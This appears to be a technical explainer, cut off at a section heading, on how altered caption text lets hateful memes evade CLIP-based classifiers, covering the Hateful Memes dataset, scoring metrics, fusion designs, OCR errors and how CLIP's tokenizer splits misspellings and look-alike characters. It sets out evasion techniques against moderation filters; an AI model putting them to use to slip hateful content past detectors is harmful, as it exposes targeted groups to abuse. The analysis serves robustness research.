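# How edited caption text evades CLIP-based hateful meme classifiers

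## What is a hateful meme, and why does its caption count as evidence?

An internet meme is usually a picture with a few words laid over it that people copy, alter and pass on. Most memes are jokes, but some attack people for their religion, race, sex or disability. Social networks carry far more images than moderators could review, so companies and researchers train classifiers to detect hateful memes. Many of the research classifiers are built on CLIP, a pair of neural networks from OpenAI that turn images and texts into comparable vectors. These classifiers need the words as well as the picture, so people who post hateful memes can evade them by altering the words while keeping the message clear to other people.

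Those overlaid words are the meme's caption. Computer-vision researchers also use "caption" for a sentence that describes a picture, but a meme's caption seldom describes its picture.

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's best-known dataset, defines hate speech as "a direct or indirect attack on people based on characteristics" from a fixed list. The characteristics are religion, caste, race, ethnicity, nationality, immigration status, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and disease. Attacks include violent or dehumanizing language, claims that a group is inferior, and calls to exclude or segregate it. Mocking a hate crime is also hate speech. Insulting a celebrity is allowed if the insult doesn't involve a listed characteristic. Attacking a terrorist organization is also allowed, but equating the organization with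 an ethnic group is hate speech. A detector therefore needs some knowledge of the world to apply this definition.

Identifying a hateful meme also requires considering the image and caption together. Kiela and colleagues use an example that is mean rather than hateful, a photograph of a skunk with the caption "love the way you smell today". The caption alone is a compliment and the photograph alone is harmless, but together they insult the recipient. With a picture of roses, the caption is a compliment again. Kumar and Nandakumar (2022), in *Hate-CLIPper*, trace the insult to a link between the skunk in the picture and the word "you" in the caption, through the word "smell".

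### The Hateful Memes dataset

Facebook released the Hateful Memes dataset in May 2020, along with a competition that offered $100,000 in prizes. The announcement, *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (Facebook AI, 2020), explained that Facebook did this because people take in a meme's words and photo together, and a machine that analyses them separately will miss the meaning.

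The researchers started with more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that were not memes left 162,000. Trained annotators then removed memes in other languages, memes that broke other content rules, and memes with slurs, on the grounds that a slur is hateful whatever the image. About 46,000 candidates remained. The dataset therefore contains few memes that a simple list of banned words would catch.

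To avoid copyright problems, annotators rebuilt each meme on a stock photograph from Getty Images, and dropped the meme if no photograph kept its original meaning. They added the caption with a custom tool that also stored it as text. Detectors tested on the dataset therefore get a clean, typed copy of every caption. On a real platform, they would have to extract the caption from the image with optical character recognition (OCR) software.

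A different group of annotators then rated the rebuilt memes as definitely hateful, definitely not hateful or unsure, and experts settled the serious disagreements. Agreement between annotators was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level). The whole process took 27 minutes of annotators' time per finished meme.

In the last step, annotators tried to make *benign confounders* for each hateful meme. Kiela and colleagues define a confounder as a "minimum replacement image or replacement text that flips the label" from hateful to non-hateful. The roses are an image confounder for the skunk meme. Keeping the skunk and changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell" gives a text confounder. Without such pairs, a classifier could score well just by learning that words like "black" or "white" tend to appear in hateful memes. With them, the same caption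 appears once in a hateful meme and once in a harmless one, and so does the same picture, so either one alone is of little use for predicting the label.

Trying to build confounders also showed which part of a meme was hateful. If no new caption could make the meme harmless, the picture was hateful on its own, and if no new picture could make it harmless, the caption was probably hateful on its own. When only one part was hateful, it was nearly always the caption.

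The finished dataset has 10,000 memes, with 8,500 for training, 500 for development and 1,000 for testing. The development and test sets have a fixed make-up:

| Type of meme | Share | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful only through the combination | 40% | Hateful |
| Hateful in the words or the picture alone | 10% | Hateful |
| Benign text confounder | 20% | Not hateful |
| Benign image confounder | 20% | Not hateful |
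| Random harmless meme | 10% | Not hateful |

Later papers sometimes get the confounders' label wrong. *HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023) describes them as labeled hateful, which would contradict the definition of a confounder and make the test set 90% hateful. It also abbreviates the dataset to FBHM, now the name of a separate benchmark from 2026.

### How researchers score detectors

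The survey *Computational Meme Understanding* (Nguyen and Ng, 2024) lists the usual metrics as accuracy, AUROC and macro-F1. Accuracy is the share of memes a detector classifies correctly. It is easy to understand but also easy to inflate on an imbalanced dataset. If a quarter of the memes are hateful, a detector that labels every meme as not hateful is 75% accurate.

A detector gives each meme a score, and memes that score above a chosen threshold count as hateful. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well those scores separate hateful memes from benign ones without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a random hateful meme scores higher than a random benign one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, which is also what a detector that passes every meme gets. Many papers multiply the value by 100. *GatedCLIP* (2026) argues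 that AUROC is useful in practice because platforms set their thresholds differently and may want to send the highest-scoring memes to human reviewers first.

Macro-F1 goes back to verdicts. Precision is the share of flagged memes that really are hateful, recall is the share of hateful memes that the detector flags, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

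Researchers calculate F1 separately for the hateful and benign classes, then take the plain average, called macro-F1. The detector that passes everything has an F1 of about 0.86 on benign memes and zero on hateful ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. That score describes its usefulness much better than its 75% accuracy does.

### The 2020 scores, and why they are history

New annotators, who were trained but not experts, reached 84.7% accuracy on the test set that Kiela and colleagues built, far above any of the baseline models. A network given only the image had 52.7% accuracy and an AUROC of 53.7, barely above chance. One given only the typed caption had 62.8% and 69.0. The best baseline, a version of Visual BERT, which processes words and image regions together, reached 69.5% and 75.4. So the caption alone helped to identify hateful memes, even in a dataset designed to defeat text-only detectors.

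Scores rose quickly with the competition. According to DrivenData's *Hateful Memes*, the organizer's results page, the top five entries scored between 0.79 and 0.84 AUROC on a new test set, with accuracies of 70–75%. The winning entry combined several vision-and-language networks and added information about race, gender and named entities from outside services. In 2022, Kumar and Nandakumar reached 0.858 AUROC on the original test set with a single CLIP-based model and none of those extra inputs. HyperAI's *Meme Classification on Hateful Memes*, a leaderboard, lists a later system at 0.911 AUROC and 82.1% accuracy. That system is built on Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and generates text.

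Kumar and Nandakumar point out that their AUROC of 85.8 beats the human score of 82.65, but the comparison favors the detector. A person who only answers yes or no on a balanced test gets an AUROC equal to their accuracy, because all the memes they call hateful tie. A detector gives finely graded scores, so its AUROC also reflects how well it ranks the memes. Even the later system on HyperAI's list is less accurate than the annotators.

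Comparing scores between papers is risky too. In *MemeTAG*, Sharma and Patil (2026) present an AUROC of 82.17 on Hateful Memes as the state of the art, though Kumar and Nandakumar had reported a higher score for Hate-CLIPper on the same test split four years earlier. Sharma and Patil's table lists Hate-CLIPper at 76.46, nine points below that earlier score, while MemeTAG beats its nearest rival by half a point. Differences in training set-up can evidently affect scores much more than differences between designs. It is much safer to compare one detector's scores before and after a change within the same study.

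Hateful Memes is also narrow. Nguyen and Ng observe that it covers only "macros", the classic template with a line or two of text on a picture, and they cite earlier work in which detectors trained on it struggled with screenshots of conversations and with plain text. Three other datasets come up repeatedly, and all of them use real posts:

- HarMeme has 3,544 memes, mostly about COVID-19, graded by how harmful they are.
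- MAMI has 11,000 memes for the detection of misogyny.
- PrideMM has 5,063 memes, posters and infographics about the LGBTQ+ movement, which Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2024), in *MemeCLIP*, collected from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit; annotators judged 49% of them hateful.

The text that accompanies the memes in these three datasets comes from Google's OCR service, errors included.

### What CLIP is

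Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two separate networks, called encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its input. Both lists have the same length (768 numbers in the version that Shah and colleagues use), so an image and a text can be compared directly.

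The comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the denominator is 1 and the similarity of two embeddings equals their dot product.

Training is contrastive, which means that CLIP learns by telling true pairs from false ones. Take a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ texts and compute the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every text $j$. Only the $N$ pairs on the diagonal of this grid are real. Training pushes their similarities up and pushes the other $N^2 - N$ down. For image $i$ the penalty is

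$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a learned number that controls how heavily near misses weigh. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, each row of the grid amounts to a multiple-choice question about which of the $N$ texts belongs to this image. Each column puts the same question the other way round, and the final loss averages the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every batch supplied more than a billion false pairings. Nobody had to label anything, because the internet had already put the images and texts together.

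CLIP is not trained to recognize hate. To build a detector, researchers usually freeze CLIP's weights and train a small classifier on its embeddings. Shah and colleagues explain that labelled memes are scarce, and that a large network retrained on a few thousand of them would memorize the examples and lose what it had learned from the 400 million pairs. Training only a small classifier also takes little compute. Kumar and Nandakumar's best version has about 5 million trainable parameters, and their models took around half an hour to train and evaluate. Newer designs such as *DARC-CLIP* (2026), GatedCLIP and MemeTAG still start from CLIP and add components to it.

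CLIP was trained mostly on images paired with matching text, such as a photo of a dog with text about a dog. This makes it less suited to memes, which often depend on a mismatch between words and picture. Detectors therefore include trained layers that adjust CLIP's embeddings before fusion, the step that combines image and text features.

CLIP also suits memes because its image encoder has a primitive ability to read, which its developers had not planned but noticed early on. To test it, they rendered sentences from film reviews as black text on a white background and trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features to judge whether each review was positive. The pictures contained nothing but words, and the classifier was right 80.5% of the time. That is about as good as an older method that averages word vectors, and well below the 97.5% that the best language models reached at the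 time. On the Hateful Memes development set, the same kind of classifier scored 77.3 AUROC from the image features alone, without the captions supplied as text, while the best of 56 other image models scored 58.6. Some of that lead may come from better recognition of what the pictures show, but the film-review test makes it likely that reading contributes too.

Even an "image-only" CLIP detector receives the caption, because the words are printed on the image. On PrideMM, Sharma and Patil report an AUROC for hate of 80.7 with image-only CLIP and 75.0 with text-only CLIP, and they conclude that visual features matter on that dataset. But the image-only score may partly reflect the printed caption. The caption reaches a CLIP-based detector both as a string through the text encoder and as pixels through the image encoder, and an edit may affect one or both.

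### When the verdict should change

In ordinary image classification, text in the picture can mislead the classifier. If a photograph shows an apple with a paper label reading "pear", a classifier that answers "pear" is wrong. The natural remedy is to make the classifier pay less attention to text, but for memes this discards evidence. Without its caption, the skunk meme is just a picture of a skunk, and a classifier can't detect the insult from the animal alone.

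A meme detector therefore has to distinguish between two kinds of caption change. Its verdict should change when a text confounder alters the message, but not when an *evasive edit* alters the caption while leaving the hateful message clear to people. Misspellings are one kind of evasive edit. For example, "love the way you smel today" is missing a letter, but it is still an insult when written over the skunk.

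The size of a change doesn't show which kind it is. Another of Kiela and colleagues' examples puts "look how many people love you" over a picture of a tumbleweed. Their text confounder swaps "love" for "hate". Although "hate" is the nastier word, they consider the edited meme harmless, because the cruel joke depended on the contrast between the kind sentence and the empty scene. A detector that ignored one-word changes would give both memes the same label and get one of them wrong.

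Hateful Memes trains and tests only this first skill. Its confounders reward a detector for reacting to small differences in wording, but its clean captions include no deliberate set of disguised copies, for which the detector's output should stay the same. A detector can therefore do very well on the benchmark and still miss a hateful meme because its caption is missing a letter. Sharma and Patil list small edits to overlaid text among MemeTAG's weaknesses, though they do not measure the effect.

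Measuring evasion takes some care, because an edit only counts as evasive if people still understand the meme. If the caption is so blurred that nobody can read the word "smell", human readers miss the insult too, so a detector that passes the meme has not been evaded.

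## How does a CLIP-based detector combine the caption with the picture?

CLIP gives a detector one vector for the picture and another for the extracted text, the caption as a string of characters. How the detector combines these vectors affects how far an altered caption can move its score.

A detector can fuse the caption and the picture at three points. In early fusion, one network processes the words and the image regions together from the start, as Visual BERT does. In late fusion, separate classifiers score the picture and the caption, and the detector averages the two scores. In intermediate fusion, separate encoders turn the picture and caption into features, which the detector combines before classifying the meme. Kumar and Nandakumar chose intermediate fusion for Hate-CLIPper. They argue that early fusion suits tasks where the text describes the image, which is seldom true of memes.

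### One meme's path through Hate-CLIPper

For the tumbleweed meme, captioned "look how many people love you", Hate-CLIPper's image encoder receives a 224 by 224 pixel image with the caption still printed on it, and its text encoder receives the typed caption. Both encoders keep their original CLIP weights. When Kumar and Nandakumar let training change those weights, AUROC on the Hateful Memes dataset was below 63.

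A trainable projection layer then adapts each embedding to memes and converts it into a vector of $n = 1{,}024$ numbers. The picture's vector is $v$ and the caption's vector is $t$.

Next comes the feature interaction matrix, which contains the product of every picture feature with every caption feature:

$$R = v\,t^{\top}, \qquad R_{ij} = v_i t_j$$

The matrix has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, so it holds 1,048,576 products, each of one picture feature and one caption feature. Real features rarely match single concepts neatly, but if one picture feature responded to empty places and one caption feature to mentions of people, one cell would hold their product, and the classifier could give that combination its own weight.

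In *cross-fusion*, the classifier gets all of these products. In *align-fusion*, it gets only the diagonal, $v_1t_1, v_2t_2, \dots, v_nt_n$, which multiplies each picture feature by the caption feature with the same number. The sum of these terms is the dot product of the two vectors, which is how CLIP measures similarity. Align-fusion keeps the terms separate, so the classifier can treat agreement on one feature differently from agreement on another. As a baseline, Kumar and Nandakumar also tried *concatenation*, which places the two vectors end to end without multiplying them.

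The classifier has one or more hidden layers of 1,024 units and an output layer that gives the probability that the meme is hateful. Each hidden unit applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the projections and the classifier to minimize the cross-entropy, $-[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 for a hateful meme and 0 for a benign one.

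These are the AUROC scores on the 1,000-meme test set:

| Fusion | Numbers passed to the classifier | One hidden layer | Best depth tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 2,048 | 79.87 | 83.80 (five layers) |
| Align-fusion | 1,024 | 85.46 | 85.80 (three layers) |
| Cross-fusion | 1,048,576 | 85.12 | 85.12 (one layer) |

Align-fusion does as well as cross-fusion with about a million weights in its first hidden layer, while cross-fusion needs over a billion. Which of the two is more accurate isn't settled, since cross-fusion was about a point ahead on the development set. Both beat concatenation, even though the products can be computed from the concatenated vectors. With only 8,500 training memes, it evidently helps to give the classifier the products directly.

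In *A CLIP-Based Siamese Approach for Meme Classification*, Huertas-Tato, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) found the same with a different detector. On Hateful Memes, adding the matching products to the concatenated vectors raised AUROC from 71.90 to 79.28, while adding the differences between the vectors instead lowered it slightly. On a dataset of COVID-19 memes, the products raised AUROC by less than a point. The products may help most on datasets designed to include confounders.

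CLIP's features contribute more than better fusion to Hate-CLIPper's lead over the 2020 baselines. One of those baselines concatenated features from two encoders that had never been trained together, and scored 67.77. Concatenating CLIP's features instead gives 79.87, a gain of 12 points. Switching from concatenation to align-fusion adds less than six points.

### What a caption edit does to the score

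The effect of an edit is easiest to see if the classifier is a *linear head*, a single layer that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose also that the edit changes only the extracted text and leaves the original words visible in the image (a *string-only edit*). Then $v$ stays the same and the caption's vector moves from $t$ to $t + \Delta t$. The score $s$ and its shift $\Delta s$ are:

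| Fusion | Score | Shift after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | $s = w_v \cdot v + w_t \cdot t + b$ | $\Delta s = w_t \cdot \Delta t$ |
| Align-fusion | $s = \sum_i w_i v_i t_i + b$ | $\Delta s = \sum_i w_i v_i \,\Delta t_i$ |
| Cross-fusion | $s = v^{\top} W t + b$ | $\Delta s = v^{\top} W \,\Delta t$ |

Each shift is the dot product of $\Delta t$ with a list of weights on the caption's features. In concatenation that list is $w_t$, which is the same for every meme, so a given change in the caption's vector moves the score by the same amount whatever the picture. In align-fusion the weight on caption feature $i$ is $w_i v_i$, and in cross-fusion the list is $W^{\top}v$, so both depend on the picture. Align-fusion is cross-fusion with every off-diagonal entry of $W$ set to zero. In all three methods, a small change in the caption's vector can move the score a lot if it lines up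 with the weights, while even a large change has no effect if it is at right angles to them.

The fixed weights also limit what concatenation can learn. Pairing the captions "look how many people love you" and "look how many people hate you" with pictures of a tumbleweed and a crowd gives four memes. The loving caption is cruel over the tumbleweed and the hating caption is cruel over the crowd, while the other two memes are harmless. Under concatenation with a linear head, the two cruel memes have the same total score as the two harmless ones, because each pair contains both pictures and both captions once. So no threshold can separate the cruel memes from the harmless ones. Late fusion by averaging has the same problem.

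A person who posts a meme would normally change the words in the image itself, which is a *rendered edit*. That can move the picture's vector too. For cross-fusion the shift becomes

$$\Delta s = v^{\top}W\,\Delta t + \Delta v^{\top}W\,t + \Delta v^{\top}W\,\Delta t$$

The last term appears only because both vectors changed, so the effect of a rendered edit isn't just the sum of its effects through each encoder, as it would be with concatenation and a linear head.

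### A worked example with two features

Give each vector just two features, and suppose the detector flags any meme that scores above 0.5. The numbers are invented:

- The tumbleweed is $v = (-0.8,\ 0.6)$ and the crowd is $v = (0.8,\ 0.6)$.
- The caption with "love" is $t = (0.8,\ 0.6)$ and the one with "hate" is $t = (-0.8,\ 0.6)$.
- Misspelling "love" as "lvoe" moves the caption's vector to $(0,\ 1)$, so $\Delta t = (-0.8,\ 0.4)$.

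For concatenation, let $w_v = (-0.5,\ 0)$ and $w_t = (0.5,\ 0)$. For align-fusion, let $w = (-1,\ 0.5)$. For cross-fusion, the diagonal of $W$ holds the same two weights as align-fusion, and the only other nonzero weight is $W_{12} = -0.5$, which pairs the first picture feature with the second caption feature. All the biases are zero.

Under align-fusion, the tumbleweed meme starts at $(-1)(-0.8)(0.8) + (0.5)(0.6)(0.6) = 0.82$. The misspelling shifts it by $(-1)(-0.8)(-0.8) + (0.5)(0.6)(0.4) = -0.52$, which leaves 0.30, and the detector misses it. The other scores follow in the same way:

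| Fusion | Tumbleweed, "love" | Tumbleweed, "lvoe" | Crowd, "love" | Crowd, "lvoe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Align-fusion | 0.82 | 0.30 | −0.46 | 0.30 |
| Cross-fusion | 1.06 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.10 |

With concatenation, the typo lowers both memes' scores by 0.40. With the other two methods, it lowers the cruel meme's score and raises the kind one's, because the lost word "love" was evidence of cruelty in the first meme and of kindness in the second.

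Cross-fusion still catches the misspelled meme here only because of the weights chosen. If $W_{12}$ were $+0.5$, the tumbleweed meme would start at 0.58, still above the threshold, and the typo would lower its score to −0.10, below it. Extra products give training more ways to make a detector robust, but they don't guarantee that it will be.

The example also shows why handling confounders correctly can make a detector vulnerable to typos. Under align-fusion, replacing "love" with "hate" lowers the tumbleweed meme's score from 0.82 to −0.46, which is correct because that version is harmless. The detector needs a large weight on the first caption feature to produce this change. But the typo moves that feature halfway to its value for "hate", so the same weight also lets the misspelled meme through. A detector could avoid this problem only if its encoder placed "lvoe" close to "love" or moved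 it in a direction that doesn't affect the score.

Real detectors have hidden layers, which make the fusion methods differ less. A hidden unit fed with concatenated vectors computes $\max(0,\ a \cdot v + c \cdot t + d)$. A small change to the caption alters the unit's output if the picture keeps the sum above zero, but not if the picture pushes the sum well below zero, where the output stays at zero. The picture can therefore change how much the words matter even without explicit products, and a few such units are enough to separate the four tumbleweed and crowd memes. The linear formulas still hold exactly for an edit too small to switch any unit on or off, with weights that depend on the meme. Larger edits change the weights, so the only practical way to find the resulting shift is to measure it.

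The products also depend on how well the encoder represents the words. Kumar and Nandakumar tested Hate-CLIPper on Tamil memes with captions transliterated into the Latin alphabet, and all three kinds of fusion performed equally well. They suggest that CLIP's training data had no such text, so its caption vectors didn't line up with its picture vectors. Badly misspelled English might cause a similar problem, though results on Tamil memes are only indirect evidence for that.

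### Later designs

*Mapping Memes to Words for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification* (Burbi, Baldrati and colleagues, 2023) describes ISSUES, a system that adds the picture to the caption as a pseudo-word. A small network makes the pseudo-word by converting CLIP's image embedding into a vector that CLIP's text encoder accepts in place of a real word. The text encoder then encodes the phrase "a photo of", followed by the pseudo-word and the meme's caption. A trained fusion network combines the resulting text features with the ordinary image features. The image projection is trained first, then the text projection and fusion network.

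On a second Hateful Memes test set, with 2,000 memes, ISSUES scored 85.51 AUROC against 84.36 for Hate-CLIPper. The simpler classifiers in the same study are more informative:

| Input to a classifier on CLIP features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Caption only | 63.43 |
| Image only, with the caption printed on it | 81.35 |
| Sum of image and caption features | 82.92 |
| Caption with the picture as a pseudo-word | 83.31 |

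Adding the extracted text to the image features gained less than two points, partly because the image encoder can already recognize some of the printed words. A detector trained on both inputs may still rely heavily on the extracted text and perform worse when it is edited. In ISSUES, an edit can also affect how the text encoder processes the pseudo-word, because the encoder processes the whole phrase together. The caption's shift $\Delta t$ then depends on the picture even before fusion.

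MemeCLIP, the detector that Shah and colleagues built alongside the PrideMM dataset, is closer to align-fusion. It freezes CLIP and projects each 768-number embedding to 1,024 numbers. A small trainable network called an adapter then adjusts each projection, and MemeCLIP blends its output with the original:

$$F = \alpha\,A(F^{\text{proj}}) + (1-\alpha)\,F^{\text{proj}}$$

Here $A$ is the adapter and $\alpha$ sets how much of the adjustment to use. MemeCLIP multiplies the two vectors feature by feature, passes the result through one more linear layer, and compares it with a learned vector for each class using a cosine classifier:

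$$Z_x = \sigma\,\frac{W_x \cdot F_{MM}}{\lVert W_x\rVert\,\lVert F_{MM}\rVert}$$

$F_{MM}$ is the combined vector, $W_x$ is the vector for class $x$ and $\sigma$ is a fixed scale. Shah and colleagues chose this classifier to cope with classes of very different sizes, but it also means that an edit has to change the direction of $F_{MM}$ to change the score. Ignoring biases, an edit that halves every product would halve the score under a linear head but leave it unchanged here.

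MemeCLIP reached an AUROC of 84.52 for hate on PrideMM, compared with 84.17 for ISSUES, 83.12 for Hate-CLIPper and 80.47 for plain concatenated CLIP features. Given the variation between training runs, it's hard to say whether MemeCLIP or ISSUES is better.

In *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed what the detector learns from rather than the fusion step. They found that Hate-CLIPper places hateful memes very close to their harmless copies, called confounders. In three examples, the cosine similarity between a hateful meme and its confounders ranged from 0.70 to 0.91, and Hate-CLIPper labeled all three hateful memes benign.

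Their method, RGCL, adds a trainable network on top of Hate-CLIPper's fused features to produce an embedding $g$ for each meme. During training it searches for the most similar meme with the same label, $g^+$, and the most similar one with the opposite label, which is often a confounder. The added loss pulls the first closer and pushes the second away, along with the other opposite-label memes in the batch:

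$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(g,\,g^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(g,\,g^+)} + \sum_{g^-} e^{\text{sim}(g,\,g^-)}}$$

After training, the similarities in the three examples were all negative, between −0.57 and −1.00. AUROC on Hateful Memes rose from 85.5 to 87.0 and accuracy from 76.0% to 78.8%. On a hand-picked set of 24 confounder memes, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, a gain of only four memes.

RGCL trains the detector on confounders but not on misspelled copies. As a partial remedy, moderators could add newly discovered disguised memes to a database without retraining the detector. A second classifier uses RGCL's embedding to label a meme by a vote among its nearest neighbors in that database, with closer neighbors counting more. Its AUROC was 86.7 when the system had trained on similar memes, but 66.6 when the detector had trained only on COVID-19 memes and the database held Hateful Memes examples.

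All of these systems leave CLIP's encoders unchanged, but *TRACE* (Koushik, Treharne and colleagues, 2026) retrains part of the text encoder. TRACE first identifies objects in the picture, then uses vision-language models to write descriptions of the meme based on both the objects and the caption. A scoring network picks the description most relevant to hate. The detector uses cross-attention to adjust the image and text features, each according to the most relevant parts of the other, and then concatenates them.

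The best version of TRACE retrains the last four layers of the text encoder and reaches 80.7% accuracy on Hateful Memes. Retraining only the last layer gives 77.4%. The choice of CLIP model matters as much. With the model that Hate-CLIPper uses, TRACE reaches only 76.4%, about the same as Hate-CLIPper (75.6% in the same paper) and below RGCL. Retraining more layers could teach the text encoder to handle odd spellings, but only if the training captions contained some. The generated descriptions might also help if the model that writes them restores the normal spelling. However, TRACE takes about eight seconds per meme, mostly to find objects and write descriptions.

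Most of these designs compress the caption into a single vector before combining it with the image. The design in *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) also matches individual words with patches of the image.

### Scores on unedited memes in 2026

In *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same retrieval-based training to Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model. This is the system with 0.911 AUROC on HyperAI's leaderboard. Without any training on memes, the model scored 71.9, well below a simple classifier on CLIP features. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to 86.3, about level with the CLIP-based detectors. Accuracy has risen further since then. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B first on background knowledge about the memes, then on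 the labels, and finally on the cases it was least sure of.

These are the results on the Hateful Memes dataset. The first three rows and the Qwen2-VL-7B row come from the same study:

| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP features with a trained classifier | 79.8 | 72.0% |
| Hate-CLIPper | 85.5 | 76.1% |
| RGCL | 87.0 | 78.8% |
| TRACE | not given | 80.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B with retrieval-based training | 91.1 | 82.1% |
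| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Xu and colleagues | not given | 83.5% |

The best accuracy is now about one percentage point below the 84.7% that human annotators reached in 2020. On PrideMM, Xu and colleagues report 80.3%, compared with 76.1% for MemeCLIP. *MemeLogos* (2026) reports 77.5% on PrideMM for a system that was not trained on that dataset.

Newer and larger models don't always do better. *GatedCLIP*, which learns how much weight to give the picture and the caption for each meme, scored an AUROC of 0.66 on Hateful Memes. Its CLIP baseline scored 0.49, no better than chance. Other researchers get about 0.80 from CLIP features, so the baseline's training set-up is probably to blame. In a *MemeLogos* comparison on another dataset, a classifier using CLIP's image and text features was right 80.8% of the time. The general-purpose model GPT-5.5 was right 77.9% of the time and missed more than two in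 five of the harmful memes.

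## How do a meme's words reach the detector, and what can an edit change?

In a CLIP-based detector, the text encoder receives the text extracted from the meme, and the image encoder receives the words as printed in the image. Editing the caption can badly disrupt one of these inputs and hardly affect the other.

### Extracting the caption with OCR

Memes are difficult for the OCR software that platforms rely on, because many have decorative fonts, busy backgrounds or text scattered around the picture. Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, tested three OCR programs on COVID-19 and political memes from the HarMeme collection. They measured the word error rate:

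$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of words in the correct text, and $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words the software got wrong, left out and added. If it outputs "love the way you smel" for "love the way you smell today", one of the six words is wrong and another is missing, so the rate is 2/6, or about 0.33. On the real memes, the rate was 0.52 for PaddleOCR, 0.55 for EasyOCR and 0.81 for Tesseract.

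These figures may exaggerate the problem. HarMeme's text came from Google's OCR service. If Breiteneder and colleagues treated that text as correct, they measured how much the programs' output differs from Google's, which isn't quite the same as measuring errors. Differences in punctuation or in the order of text boxes can also raise the measured error rate without changing the meaning.

Still, the errors affect detection. Breiteneder and colleagues gave PaddleOCR's output to MOMENTA, a 2021 detector that combines CLIP features with information about objects and faces. Its F1 score for sorting COVID-19 memes into three levels of harm fell from 52.1 to 40.8. With no extracted text at all, its score was 16.6, even though the images still showed the words. A detector that always had extracted text during training can evidently fail without it. The same study proposes a training method that reduces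 this dependence on extracted text.

Nobody had edited these memes to fool the software, so some hateful memes probably escape detection because of OCR errors alone. OCR can also undo an edit, since software that favors dictionary words may turn "smel" back into "smell" before the detector receives it.

### How CLIP's tokenizer handles a misspelling

The text encoder doesn't work on letters directly. A program called a tokenizer first converts the string into tokens, which are numbered pieces of text from a fixed list of about 49,000. OpenAI's tokenizer for CLIP is public, and OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.utils.tokenizer* includes a copy. It works in this order:

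1. It repairs some kinds of garbled text, reduces repeated spaces to one and converts capitals to lowercase.
2. It splits the text into chunks. Letters in a row usually stay together, each digit becomes its own chunk, and punctuation is separate from both.
3. It breaks each chunk into bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and joins neighboring pieces according to a ranked list of pairs until no listed pair remains.

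Common words usually become one token and rare ones several. In the examples in *CLIP Byte Pair Encoding JavaScript Port*, "hello" is a single token, number 3306. "HELLO" produces the same token. In "h3llo", however, the second step separates "h", "3" and "llo", so the text encoder gets at least three tokens, none of them 3306. A person still recognizes the word, but the text encoder can connect it with "hello" only if it learned in training what that sequence of tokens means.

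Even adding an ordinary ending to a word can change all of its tokens. In the same examples, "magnificent" is token 10724, but "magnificently" is tokens 9725 and 2922.

A misspelled word can also split into pieces with meanings of their own. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a language model's tokenizer splitting "youneg", a misspelling of "young", into "you" and "neg". *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of language-model tokenizers, found that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors. CLIP's tokenizer keeps common words whole, so it probably has the same weakness, although neither paper's examples come from CLIP.

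Look-alike characters cause a similar problem because their bytes differ. The Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о" look the same in most fonts, but the standard encoding stores the Latin letter as one byte and the Cyrillic letter as two. The tokenizer therefore can't build token 3306 from a "hello" that ends in the Cyrillic letter.

An edit that changes a caption's tokens may still leave its embedding similar, because the text encoder processes the whole caption together and may recover the meaning from the other words. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, tested this by editing 190 image search queries in various ways and comparing the results that seven CLIP models returned from about a million video stills. Changing the case made no difference in most models. Typos left the results fairly similar, although even adding a period at the end of a query changed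 some of them. Synonyms and paraphrases kept the meaning but left very little overlap with the original results.

A paraphrase may therefore change the text encoder's output more than a typo does. But search results are more sensitive to small changes in the embedding than a hate detector's classification is. When thousands of stills have nearly equal scores, a tiny shift can reorder them, while a yes-or-no classification changes only if the score crosses the threshold.

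The average typo also does much less damage than the worst one. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, used CLIP to sort news stories by topic. The version of CLIP that Hate-CLIPper uses got 74.4% right. When a program searched each story for a single-character change that would cause a mistake, accuracy fell to 44.7%. With four changes per story, it was close to zero. The test allowed changes that turned one English word into another, so some edited stories may have lost part of their meaning.

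### How CLIP's image encoder recognizes words

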